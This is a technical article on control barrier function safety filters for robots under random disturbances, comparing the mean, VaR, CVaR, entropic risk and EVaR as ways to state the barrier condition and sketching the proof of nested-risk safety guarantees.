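# Barrier Functions Built on Conditional Value-at-Risk and Other Risk Measures

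## What a barrier function filter does and what noise changes

Engineers use a control barrier function to keep a machine inside a set of states they consider safe. The designer defines a score that is positive when the machine is inside that set and negative when it is outside, and a small program checks every command before it reaches the motors. If a command would make the score fall too fast, the program replaces it with the nearest command that would not. The idea appeals to people who build learned controllers. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* that these controllers often perform remarkably well on complex tasks but come with very limited safety guarantees.

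The basic theory assumes that the program can predict the next state exactly. But real machines slip, their sensors make errors, and people nearby turn without warning. When the next state is random, the score is random too, so "the score must not fall too fast" can mean several things. Some methods make it precise with a risk measure such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

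### The condition without noise

At each time step, the machine has a state (position, speed, heading and so on), the controller picks a control u, and a model of the machine gives the next state. The safety score h is a function of the state that is zero or more exactly when the state is safe, and the safe set is all states where h ≥ 0. For a robot among obstacles, a common choice of h is the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of the minimum allowed distance. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses h = 0.5² − y² for a four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide, where y is the robot's distance from the centre line.

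The obvious rule would be to require h(next) ≥ 0. The discrete-time barrier condition is stricter:

h(next) ≥ α h(now)

Here α, the retention rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives back the obvious rule, as Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. With α = 1, the score may not fall at all.

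This keeps a noise-free machine safe. After one step the score is at least α h(start), and applying the condition at each step shows that after k steps it is at least αᵏ h(start). If the machine starts in the safe set, h(start) is zero or more, so the score never falls below zero and the machine never leaves the set.

Suppose a robot is h metres from a wall. If it starts at h = 1 and advances u metres in one step, its next score is 1 − u. With α = 0.5, the condition is 1 − u ≥ 0.5, so the robot can advance at most 0.5 metres. From half a metre away it can advance at most 0.25 metres, from a quarter of a metre at most 0.125, and so on, so it never reaches the wall. With α = 0, it could advance the whole metre in one step and stop at the wall.

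Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, studied controllers that plan a few steps ahead under a plain distance constraint. This constraint has no effect until the states the robot could reach within the planning horizon overlap the obstacle, so the robot swerves late. The barrier condition can restrict the robot while it is still far from the obstacle, making it slow down earlier. But as α rises, fewer controls satisfy the condition, and eventually none may.

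Zeng and colleagues and many later papers write 1 − γ instead of α. The two parameters are easy to confuse because reducing γ makes the filter more cautious, while reducing α makes it less cautious.

If the designer also imposes the condition outside the safe set (some definitions cover only safe states), the machine has to head back towards the boundary. With a score of −1 and α = 0.5, for example, the next score must be at least −0.5, and the one after that at least −0.25.

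An older, continuous-time version limits how fast h falls at every instant. But computers issue commands at intervals, and *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) points out that a filter built on the continuous condition but solved step by step guarantees safety only approximately. Most work on risk measures starts from the discrete form.

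### The filter

The condition says which controls are acceptable. The safety filter picks one of them. It takes the output u_nom of some other controller, the nominal controller, and solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the allowed controls u, subject to h(next) ≥ α h(now)

If u_nom already satisfies the condition, the filter returns it unchanged. In the wall example, the filter keeps a nominal command of 0.3 and reduces one of 0.8 to 0.5.

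The filter does not require the nominal controller to be safe, or even sensible. In *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020) call it the "legacy" controller and assume only that somebody wants to keep most of its behaviour. In the crowd-navigation system that Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *DiffCVaR*, it is a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a reward). The filter compares only the present score with the next one and does not take into account where the robot is trying to go, so a robot can stay safe but get stuck.

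The filter works only if every safe state has a control that satisfies the condition. A score with this property is called a control barrier function, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies finding one when the controls have limits as the main difficulty of the method. Distance to the wall works as a score for a robot that can stop within one step. It fails for a truck moving at 20 metres per second one metre from the wall, because the distance is still positive but the truck can't brake in time. A valid score for the truck must also include its speed.

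Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, search for such scores automatically. They train a candidate h on sampled states, then run a verification algorithm that searches the whole region for a state where the condition fails. They add any such state to the training set and train again, repeating until the algorithm finds none.

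### What noise does to the condition

Now let the floor be slippery. The robot is still 1 m from the wall and still advances by u, but the next score is

h(next) = 1 − u + w

where the noise w is 0 with probability 0.94, −0.2 with probability 0.05 (a small slip towards the wall) and −1.0 with probability 0.01 (a long skid). The retention rate stays at α = 0.5. If the robot advances by 0.5, the limit from the noise-free case, its next score will be 0.5, 0.3 or −0.5. Does it satisfy the condition? Usually.

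One response is to filter as if w were always zero and hope that the margin in α absorbs the disturbance. Mestres and colleagues tried this on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree GO2, crossing a course three metres long and one metre wide with a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. With the filter that assumed zero disturbance, the slope consistently pushed the robot out of the safe set, much as it did with no filter. A filter built on 5,000 recorded steps of disturbance data kept the robot inside the set in four of five runs, though this is a small sample.

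Cosner and colleagues observe that if the noise has no largest possible value, as in the usual bell-curve model, a machine in a bounded safe set will eventually leave it with probability one, because some single draw will be large enough to push it out. Under such noise, a safety guarantee can only give a probability of staying in the set for a limited number of steps.

What remains is to decide which feature of the distribution of h(next) has to clear the bar α h(now).

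The least strict choice is to constrain the mean, requiring E[h(next)] ≥ α h(now). In the wall example the noise averages 0.05 × (−0.2) + 0.01 × (−1.0) = −0.02, so the mean next score is 0.98 − u. The robot may therefore advance by u ≤ 0.48, two centimetres less than on a dry floor. If it advances the full 0.48, then one time in a hundred its next score is −0.48, which means it has hit the wall.

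The mean ignores spread. Good outcomes offset bad ones, so a distribution can have a comfortably positive average while a substantial part of it lies below zero. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore accept safety on average only where the aggregate over many runs is what matters, and Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, take the same position. This criticism is fair for a single step, but it somewhat understates what the condition provides over many steps. Cosner and colleagues showed that if the mean condition holds at every step and h has an upper limit, one can bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026) still build on the mean condition in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, applying it to machines that have to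 estimate their own state from noisy measurements.

Many filters that appear to constrain the average score of the next state actually constrain the score of the average next state, which is easier to compute. The two are equal when h is a straight-line function, as with the wall, but they differ in the corridor. Suppose the robot's next position is on the centre line on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The score of the average position is 0.25, but the average score is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. Whenever h curves downwards like this, the filter overestimates the average score and so enforces a weaker condition. Cosner and colleagues add a correction term to make up the difference.

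**A set probability.** The designer can instead pick a small number δ and require that P[h(next) ≥ α h(now)] ≥ 1 − δ. Mestres et al. and Teuwen et al. both use this version, which has the advantage that an engineer can explain a probability of failure to a client. The requirement limits a quantile of the score, known in finance as value-at-risk.

This version limits the probability of failure but ignores its severity. A next score just short of the bar counts as much toward δ as an equally likely collision at full speed. If the skid in the wall example were ten metres long instead of one, the permitted advance would be the same for any δ of 0.01 or more. In the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) even group probabilities with means as "risk-neutral", because the probability of an event is the average of a variable that equals one when the event happens and zero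 when it does not. Ignoring severity doesn't matter if every breach of the safe set is equally fatal, but it may matter in other applications.

**The worst-case condition** must hold for every value the noise can take. In the wall example, the robot must allow for the skid, so 1 − u − 1.0 ≥ 0.5, which gives u ≤ −0.5. The robot has to back away by at least half a metre. If it cannot reverse, no control satisfies the condition.

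Checking every possible w is hopeless when there are infinitely many of them. Shakhesi and colleagues replace the lot with a single inequality: the score of the noise-free next state must clear the bar by a margin L × w_max, where w_max is the size of the largest disturbance and L is the most that h can change per unit change in the state. In the wall example L and w_max are both 1, the inequality becomes 1 − u ≥ 0.5 + 1, and the limit is again −0.5. (In more complicated systems the margin usually overshoots, and the limit comes out tighter than it need be.)

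Planning for the worst case ignores likelihood. The skid could have a probability of one in a million and the robot would still have to retreat. At distance h the limit is u ≤ 0.5h − 1, which is zero at two metres, so this robot can do no work that requires it to stand closer to a wall than that. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot that plans for the worst case and finds no acceptable path through the rubble. The method does not apply to noise without a largest value. Where a largest value exists but is not well known, Teuwen and colleagues call the results overly conservative. In exchange for these limitations, the designer gets a guarantee for every step of an unlimited run, as long as the assumed bound on the noise is right.

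A risk measure ρ reduces a distribution to one number, giving bad outcomes extra weight, and the condition becomes ρ[h(next)] ≥ α h(now). CVaR, the usual choice, averages the score over the worst fraction β of outcomes. It equals the mean at β = 1 and approaches the worst case as β shrinks towards zero. In the wall example, the CVaR limit therefore lies between retreating by 0.5 m and advancing by 0.48 m, depending on β.

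CVaR disregards everything above the tail, which matters little for safety. Using it in practice requires choosing β and knowing what the tail looks like, and the tail is the part of the distribution that data cover worst. Mestres et al. and Teuwen et al., who both prefer set probabilities, say that controllers based on CVaR tend to be too cautious in practice.

### Which tail

High values of the score h are safe, so the danger lies in the lower tail of its distribution. "Worst" here means lowest, and a risk measure of h has to be large for the machine to be safe. Ahmadi and colleagues and Singletary and colleagues both use this convention.

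Much of the risk literature uses the opposite sign convention. It grew up in finance, where the quantity of interest is a loss, so high values are bad and the danger lies in the upper tail. The survey by Akella and colleagues follows this convention, with costs such as the negative of the distance to an obstacle. Some barrier-function papers do too. For example, *A Risk-Aware Control* (2023) states its condition in terms of the loss −h, as CVaR[−h(next)] ≤ −α h(now), and requires it to hold for every distribution in a given set. The lower-tail CVaR of h is minus the upper-tail CVaR of −h, so converting between the conventions takes two sign flips.

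It is easy to drop one of the two signs, as Ahmadi and colleagues did in their 2020 paper. They define CVaR in words as the average of the lower tail, but their optimisation formula for computing it gives the average of the upper tail. Singletary and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, print the formula with the correct signs. The error can make an unsafe action appear safe. If the robot at the wall stands still, its next score is 1, 0.8 or 0. With β = 0.01, the lower-tail average is 0, which is below the required 0.5, whereas the 2020 formula returns 1.

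## Choosing a risk measure for the next step

The usual candidates for ρ in the condition ρ[h(next)] ≥ α h(now) are value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk, entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk. All four rise by c when every outcome rises by c. For the robot one metre from the wall, with α = 0.5, the condition therefore reduces to

u ≤ 0.5 + ρ[w]

where w is still 0 with probability 0.94, −0.2 with probability 0.05 and −1.0 with probability 0.01. The examples below use a risk level of β = 0.05.

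### Four summaries of the lower tail

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the highest level that the score falls below with probability at most β. The slip w falls below −0.2 one time in a hundred, and below any higher level at least six times in a hundred. Its VaR is therefore −0.2, and the robot may advance 0.30 m. A VaR filter is the set-probability condition with δ = β.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the worst β of outcomes, which here are all the skids (1 per cent) and four-fifths of the small slips (4 per cent):

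(0.01 × (−1.0) + 0.04 × (−0.2)) / 0.05 = −0.36

The robot may advance 0.14 m.

A popular shortcut is to define CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or beyond VaR, which Akella and colleagues offer as the intuitive reading. This is right for smooth distributions but wrong for the wall example, where it counts all the small slips instead of four-fifths of them and gives −0.33. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the correct calculation as one that "splits the atom" of probability at VaR. CVaR is then a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the outcomes strictly beyond it, here 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−1.0) = −0.36. The distinction matters because any finite set of samples also has its probability concentrated at individual points, which is the reason *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* gives for working out the discrete case.

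There is a second way to write CVaR, which comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Converted from losses to a score X, it reads

CVaR[X] = max over z of { z − (1/β) E[max(z − X, 0)] }

The variable z is a trial threshold. Raising z increases the first term but also the average shortfall below z, which the formula multiplies by 1/β = 20. With z = 0, the expression equals 0 − 20 × 0.02 = −0.40. With z = −0.2, only the skid falls short, by 0.8, and the result is −0.2 − 20 × 0.008 = −0.36. With z = −1, the result is −1. The maximum, −0.36, is the CVaR, and the z that attains it, −0.2, is the VaR, so one optimisation gives both.

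Entropic risk works differently. It has no cut-off and weights every outcome x by exp(−θx):

entropic risk of X = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)]

With θ = 5, a step without a slip has weight 1, a small slip 2.7 and a skid 148. The average weight is 0.94 + 0.136 + 1.484 = 2.56, its logarithm is 0.94, and dividing by −5 gives −0.19. The robot may advance 0.31 m, slightly more than under VaR. As θ goes to zero, entropic risk approaches the mean, and as θ grows it approaches the worst case. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) also gives an approximation for small θ, the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, which is exact for Gaussian noise. Here it gives −0.05 instead of −0.19, because the variance gives little weight to a skid that happens once in a hundred steps.

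Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) combines the exponential weighting with a level β. It comes from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the probability of a low score for any θ > 0:

P[X ≤ c] ≤ exp(θc) E[exp(−θX)]

Set the right-hand side equal to β and solve for c. The answer is the entropic risk of X plus (ln β)/θ, and the score falls to that level or below with probability at most β. Every θ yields a valid c, and EVaR is the highest of them:

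EVaR[X] = max over θ > 0 of { entropic risk of X at θ + (ln β)/θ }

For the wall, θ = 5 gives −0.19 − 0.60 = −0.79 and θ = 7 gives −0.78. The best θ is about 5.9, where EVaR is −0.77. The limit is u ≤ −0.27, so the robot has to back away from the wall.

For every distribution, worst case ≤ EVaR ≤ CVaR ≤ VaR. CVaR cannot exceed VaR because it averages the quantiles at and below level β. Entropic risk has no fixed place in this order, since θ can put it anywhere between the worst case and the mean. The mean can be above or below VaR. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2020) gives an ordering that would always put the mean on the safe side of VaR, but the mean of w is −0.02, which is below its VaR of 0 at β = 0.07.

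Risk measures with the same β can also differ in how cautious they are. At the wall, an EVaR filter would need a β of about 0.38 to permit the same 0.14 m that CVaR permits at β = 0.05.

### A longer skid

Now suppose the skid is three metres long instead of one, and still happens once in a hundred steps.

| Measure | Value of w, 1 m skid | Limit on u | Value of w, 3 m skid | Limit on u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
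| Mean | −0.02 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 5 | −0.19 | 0.31 | −2.08 | −1.58 |
| VaR, β = 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| CVaR, β = 0.05 | −0.36 | 0.14 | −0.76 | −0.26 |
| EVaR, β = 0.05 | −0.77 | −0.27 | −2.31 | −1.81 |
| Worst case | −1.00 | −0.50 | −3.00 | −2.50 |

VaR does not change. CVaR falls by 0.40, because the skid makes up a fifth of the tail and has become two metres longer. Entropic risk falls by almost 1.9 and goes from the most permissive of the four to the second strictest. Its weight on the skid has risen from exp(5), about 148, to exp(15), about 3.3 million, so the skid now determines the result almost alone. These changes show each measure's tail sensitivity, which is how much its value changes when a rare outcome gets worse without getting more likely.

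*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a more extreme example with two options. The first costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At a level of 0.3, the second option has the lower VaR, by 0.01, but the first has the lower CVaR.

A more sensitive risk measure is not always better. The entropic filter was, in effect, tuned for skids of about a metre, and a designer satisfied with its 0.31 m would probably not have predicted a retreat of 1.58 m. CVaR moves in proportion to the change, so its response is easier to predict.

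### The coherence axioms

Many formulas respond to bad outcomes, but some have serious defects. Engineers often add a multiple of the variance to the mean cost. Majumdar and Pavone apply this rule to two controllers facing four equally likely disturbances. The first controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second. The first controller's lower cost in one outcome widens the spread, and variance penalises spread below the mean as well as above it. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, finds a similar flaw in safety margins set as a number of standard deviations.

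In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Stated for a safety score, where higher is better, the properties are as follows.

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ[X] ≤ ρ[Y]. When one control leaves the robot at least as safe as another whatever the noise does, the filter never rates it lower.
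- Translation invariance: ρ[X + c] = ρ[X] + c. Starting ten centimetres further from the wall is worth exactly ten centimetres of advance.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ[kX] = kρ[X] for k ≥ 0. Changing the units of the score from metres to centimetres does not change which controls pass.
- Superadditivity: ρ[X + Y] ≥ ρ[X] + ρ[Y]. If engineers work out a margin for each disturbance separately, the sum of the margins is enough for all of them together. (For costs the inequality points the other way and its name is subadditivity.)

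VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth. Suppose a patch of ice and a gust of wind each push the robot one metre towards the wall with probability 0.04, independently of each other. At β = 0.05 each hazard has a VaR of 0, because its probability is below β, so an engineer who checks them one at a time concludes that neither needs any margin. But the probability that at least one of them strikes is 1 − 0.96² = 0.078, which is above β, so the VaR of the combined push is −1 and the robot needs a margin of one metre.

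CVaR passes this test. Each hazard alone has a CVaR of −0.04/0.05 = −0.8, so the separate margins add up to 1.6 m. When the hazards are combined, both strike with probability 0.0016 and exactly one strikes in the rest of the worst 5 per cent, which gives a CVaR of −1.03. The separate margins are therefore safe, though larger than necessary.

The argument against VaR is general. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) need only two bad events that each have probability at most β but whose union has probability greater than β. They note that the problem disappears when all the quantities are jointly Gaussian and β is at most one half, so an engineer with Gaussian noise and a linear score would never encounter it.

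Entropic risk and EVaR are often confused because their names are similar, but only EVaR is coherent. Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity. If someone converts the wall model to centimetres but leaves θ at 5, the entropic risk of w goes from −0.19 m to about −99 cm, and a permitted advance of 31 cm becomes a required retreat of 49 cm on the same floor. Hau and colleagues prove that multiplying the score by k has the same effect as multiplying θ by k and then multiplying the resulting risk by k, so dividing θ by 100 corrects the error. This correction is easy for metres and centimetres, but harder when h is a squared distance or the output of a neural network, because one unit then has little intuitive meaning.

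Entropic risk also fails superadditivity. If two identical slips always happen together, their sum is 2w, whose entropic risk at θ = 5 is −1.08, well below twice the value for one slip, −0.19. Entropic risk does have a weaker property, convexity, which for a score means concavity. That is, the value of a blend of two scores is at least the same blend of their values. Researchers therefore call entropic risk a convex risk measure, a broader class that includes every coherent measure.

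### Coherent measures as worst-case means

The four axioms have a consequence that is not obvious from reading them. Every coherent measure of a score equals the lowest mean over some set of alternative distributions:

ρ[X] = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X]

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control*, state the theorem for finitely many outcomes, where a measure is coherent if and only if it has this form with a closed convex set 𝒬. The measure is the mean if 𝒬 contains only the original distribution P, and the worst case if 𝒬 contains every distribution over the same outcomes. The measures in between differ in how far Q may move from P.

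*Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2022) lists the sets for several measures. For CVaR, Q can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/β. At β = 0.05 the factor is 20, so the skid's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.20. The small slip then has the remaining probability of 0.80, and the normal step has 0. The mean under these probabilities is 0.20 × (−1.0) + 0.80 × (−0.2) = −0.36, the same CVaR as before.

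EVaR limits the distribution Q as a whole. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, may be at most −ln β, or about 3.0 here. No separate cap applies to any one outcome, so the worst Q can concentrate on the skid. It assigns probabilities of about 0.765 to the skid, 0.035 to the small slip and 0.20 to the normal step, which gives a mean of −0.77.

EVaR never exceeds CVaR because both are minimums over sets of distributions, and the EVaR set contains the CVaR set. If Q/P is at most 1/β everywhere, then the average of ln(Q/P) is at most ln(1/β) = −ln β, so every distribution in the CVaR set is also in the EVaR set.

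Changing the set of allowed distributions Q changes the risk measure. Dixit and colleagues include a measure based on total variation distance, in which Q can differ from the model by a fixed amount of probability, moved from any outcomes to any others. If that amount is 0.05, the worst Q on the slippery floor moves it from normal steps to skids. The mean becomes −0.07, and the robot may advance 0.43 m. This measure suits a designer who would otherwise use the mean but wants to allow for an error of up to five percentage points in the model.

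Entropic risk, being convex but not coherent, has no such set. Föllmer and Weber describe what replaces it: every Q is allowed, at a price. For entropic risk the price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by θ, so that

entropic risk of X = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/θ) KL(Q, P) }

At θ = 5, the minimising Q raises the probability of the skid to 0.58. The mean under Q is −0.59 and the divergence penalty is 0.40, which sum to −0.19. This also explains the jump when the skid got longer. The divergence does not depend on the skid's length, so the penalty for moving probability onto the skid stayed the same while the damage tripled.

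The dual form shows that a coherent filter also protects against some errors in the model. A CVaR condition at β = 0.05 guarantees the mean condition even if the model understates the probability of each bad outcome by a factor of up to 20. But the alternative distributions can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability in P, so if the model contains no skids, the filter won't protect against them at any β.

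### Whether a robot needs a coherent measure

Majumdar and Pavone wrote the best-known argument for bringing these axioms into robotics. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes an owner deposit enough money to cover any costs the robot may cause, and they treat the size of that deposit as the robot's risk. The axioms then become rules that a reasonable agency would follow. A car that costs more than another in both sunshine and rain should not need a smaller deposit. Two robots working together should not need more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may make up for the other's failure. They point to banking, where the Basel Committee decided in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk, and they expect that regulators may one day prescribe approved risk measures for robots.

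Majumdar and Pavone ask for two further properties. Law invariance means that the risk depends only on the probabilities of the different costs, not on which events produce them. Comonotone additivity means that when two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks, because neither can offset the other. A measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Majumdar and Pavone call these measures distortion risk metrics. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls them coherent distortion measures and uses "distortion" for a wider class of measures that need not be convex.

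EVaR is coherent but falls outside the recommended class, as an example shows. Suppose w is split into a slip of 0.2 m that happens in 6 per cent of steps and a further 0.8 m in the 1 per cent of steps that turn into skids. The two parts rise and fall together, so combining them brings no diversification. Their EVaRs are −0.20 and −0.61, which add up to −0.81, but the EVaR of the whole is −0.77, as if there were a small diversification benefit. The CVaRs of the parts are −0.20 and −0.16, which add up to exactly the CVaR of the whole, −0.36.

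The argument may not fully carry over to a barrier function. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are amounts of money, which people can add up and set aside, whereas a safety score is a distance, a squared distance, or something more abstract. They also doubt that subadditivity makes sense for low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot that is penalised both for leaning and for looking away from its target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so their "separate" risks have no clear meaning. A safety filter that checks one score at every time step is also low-level control, so the same doubt applies to it.

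That weakens the diversification argument, but three of the axioms are still justified. Without monotonicity, a filter could reject a control that is safer in every outcome. Translation invariance gives the margin a physical meaning. Positive homogeneity matters because h and 2h describe the same safe set, and it would be odd for the filter to treat them differently. VaR satisfies all three, so the reasons to prefer CVaR in a one-score filter are mostly that it accounts for severity and that it is concave, which helps when the filter has to solve for u.

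Föllmer and Weber raise a different objection to the axioms. They consider positive homogeneity questionable because it implies that if a position is acceptable, one a million times larger is acceptable too. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the standard reason for doubt: in a market with few buyers, a very large holding is harder to sell, so its risk grows faster than its size. Similarly, a robot crash at twice the speed releases four times the energy. A designer can account for this in h and still use a coherent risk measure. However, Majumdar and Pavone warn that shaping a cost function to express risk aversion soon turns into "cost function hacking".

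A further objection to CVaR is that, unlike VaR, it is not robust in the classical statistical sense. A small change in the distribution usually has little effect on VaR, however extreme the outcomes involved, but it can change CVaR greatly. If the three-metre skid were a sensor fault in one reading out of a hundred, it would more than double the CVaR margin, from 0.36 m to 0.76 m, and leave the VaR margin unchanged. Föllmer and Weber reply that measures like CVaR are meant to be sensitive to the tail, and that CVaR gets the highest possible score under a newer definition of robustness that takes tails into account. Both replies are fair, but neither helps an engineer tell a real skid from a sensor fault.

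VaR is also elicitable, which means that one can score forecasts of it against actual outcomes so that the true value gets the best score on average. Among coherent measures, only a less familiar family called expectiles has this property, so CVaR at levels below 1 lacks it. Statisticians disagree about whether elicitability is essential for checking a risk model against records. Föllmer and Weber conclude that no measure based on the distribution alone has every property one might want.

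### What speaks for each measure

CVaR is the most reasonable default for a filter whose violations differ in severity. It responds in proportion to the size of rare failures, and its single parameter is a fraction of outcomes, which an engineer can explain. In *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017) criticize CVaR for ignoring outcomes above the tail and show that EVaR is monotone in a stronger sense. If every step without a slip carried the robot 0.1 m away from the wall, CVaR at β = 0.05 would stay at −0.36, while EVaR would rise from −0.77 to −0.75. This sensitivity to improvements in good outcomes may matter to an investor, but it is of little use in a safety filter.

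VaR is the better choice when every violation is equally bad. Majumdar and Pavone accept probability constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions. A team can also check a VaR filter by counting how often the score falls below the threshold, without judging how bad each failure was.

EVaR can be easier to compute than CVaR. Dixit and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that CVaR is hard to compute efficiently even for a sum of independent random variables. With EVaR, the expectation of the exponential of the sum is the product of the separate expectations, so a disturbance with many independent parts causes no difficulty. But EVaR is also more cautious. At the wall, EVaR at β = 0.05 lies more than three-quarters of the way from the mean to the worst case. And if the lower tail is so heavy that E[exp(−θX)] is infinite for every θ, both EVaR and entropic risk are minus infinity and no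 control satisfies the barrier condition.

Entropic risk is the hardest of the four to set, because its parameter θ is not a probability and depends on the units of h. Its advantage is in problems with several steps. Hau and colleagues show that computing it stage by stage, by taking the entropic risk of the entropic risk, gives the same number as computing the entropic risk of the final outcome in a single calculation. VaR, CVaR and EVaR do not have this property. For example, the CVaR of tomorrow's CVaR generally differs from the CVaR of the final outcome.

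## Writing the barrier condition and proving what it guarantees

In 2020 Ahmadi and colleagues put CVaR into the discrete-time barrier condition and proved a guarantee for it, in work published in a journal as *Risk-Averse Control via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2021). In 2022 Singletary and colleagues extended the proof to every coherent risk measure. Both results turn a single-step condition into a lower bound on the risk of the score any number of steps later. This risk is nested, meaning that the one-step measure is applied repeatedly, from the last step back to the first.

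### The definition and its assumptions

A score h is a CVaR barrier function if some retention rate α between 0 and 1 satisfies

CVaR[h(next)] ≥ α h(now)

at every state. A risk control barrier function (RCBF) satisfies the same condition with any coherent measure ρ in place of CVaR. Later work such as *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) keeps the same one-step and nested risk measures.

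Ahmadi and colleagues leave the control out of their definition and introduce it only when they set up the filter. *A Risk-Aware Control* explicitly requires that, for each state, there exist a control that satisfies the condition. That control may depend on the state but not on the noise, which occurs after the control is chosen.

For the robot in front of the wall, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the condition at distance h is u ≤ 0.5h − 0.36. At one metre, this gives the earlier limit of 0.14 m. The robot has to stop advancing at 0.72 m and back off if it is closer. The condition also has to hold on the far side of the wall, so from here on it helps to picture the wall as a painted line that the robot can cross and come back from.

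Both papers assume discrete time and a known initial state for the robot. They also assume that the noise takes finitely many values with fixed, known probabilities, and that it is independent of the past and of the present state and control. Limiting the noise to finitely many values is mostly a convenience that ensures every risk is finite. The proof also works for continuous noise as long as the risks exist.

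Independence matters more. Suppose ice comes in patches, so that after one skid the probability of another rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes are then all skids, and the CVaR of w is −1 instead of −0.36. A filter that still uses −0.36 violates the condition just when skids are more likely. A designer can fix this by adding "on a patch of ice" to the state, so that the probabilities depend on information available to the filter.

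The most demanding assumption is that the condition holds at every state, inside and outside the safe set. If the robot can reverse by at most 0.5 m per step, the condition fails wherever h is below −0.28. Two skids in a row take a robot that starts at one metre to h = −0.71, where the condition fails. Strictly, the proof needs the condition only at states the robot can reach under the noise within the run, but these often still cover a large region.

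### The proof

Ahmadi and colleagues call a system CVaR-safe if the nested CVaR of h(xₜ) is at least zero at every time t. For two steps, we calculate the nested CVaR by finding the CVaR of h(x₂) given each possible x₁, then taking the CVaR of the resulting values.

The proof is by induction, and two steps are enough to see how it works. The same proof applies to CVaR and any other coherent risk measure ρ.

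1. At the start the condition gives ρ[h(x₁)] ≥ α h(x₀). This needs no axiom.
2. After the first step the robot is at some state x₁, where the condition holds again: ρ[h(x₂) | x₁] ≥ α h(x₁). At time zero nobody knows x₁, so both sides are random, but the inequality is true for every x₁ that can occur.
3. Apply ρ to both sides. By monotonicity the inequality survives: ρ[ρ[h(x₂) | x₁]] ≥ ρ[α h(x₁)].
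4. By positive homogeneity α comes out in front: ρ[α h(x₁)] = α ρ[h(x₁)].
5. Line 1 bounds what is left: α ρ[h(x₁)] ≥ α² h(x₀).

Repeating lines 2 to 5 for each further step gives

ρᵗ[h(xₜ)] ≥ αᵗ h(x₀)

where ρᵗ means ρ nested t times. If the robot starts in the safe set, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the system is CVaR-safe.

We can check this with the slippery floor example. A robot that starts at one metre and always advances as far as the filter allows has a score of 0.86, 0.66 or −0.14 after one step. From each of these states, the CVaR of the next score is half the current score, which gives 0.43, 0.33 or −0.07. The CVaR of these values is 0.2 × (−0.07) + 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.25, which is exactly α² times the starting score. The ordinary CVaR of the score after two steps, computed directly from its distribution, is 0.36.

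The same example shows why line 2 needs the condition to hold outside the safe set. Suppose the filter switched off at −0.14 and the nominal controller drove two metres further. The CVaR from that state would be −2.50 instead of −0.07, and the nested CVaR would be −0.24.

The proof uses only two of the four axioms, monotonicity in line 3 and positive homogeneity in line 4. VaR satisfies both, so the same theorem holds for nested VaR when the filter uses VaR, even though VaR is not coherent. The proof fails at line 3 for mean minus variance, which is not monotone because it can rank a score below another that is never better. Both papers list convexity as an axiom, which is the right form for costs, but the lower-tail CVaR of a score is concave. This error doesn't affect the proof with a constant α, which uses neither convexity nor concavity.

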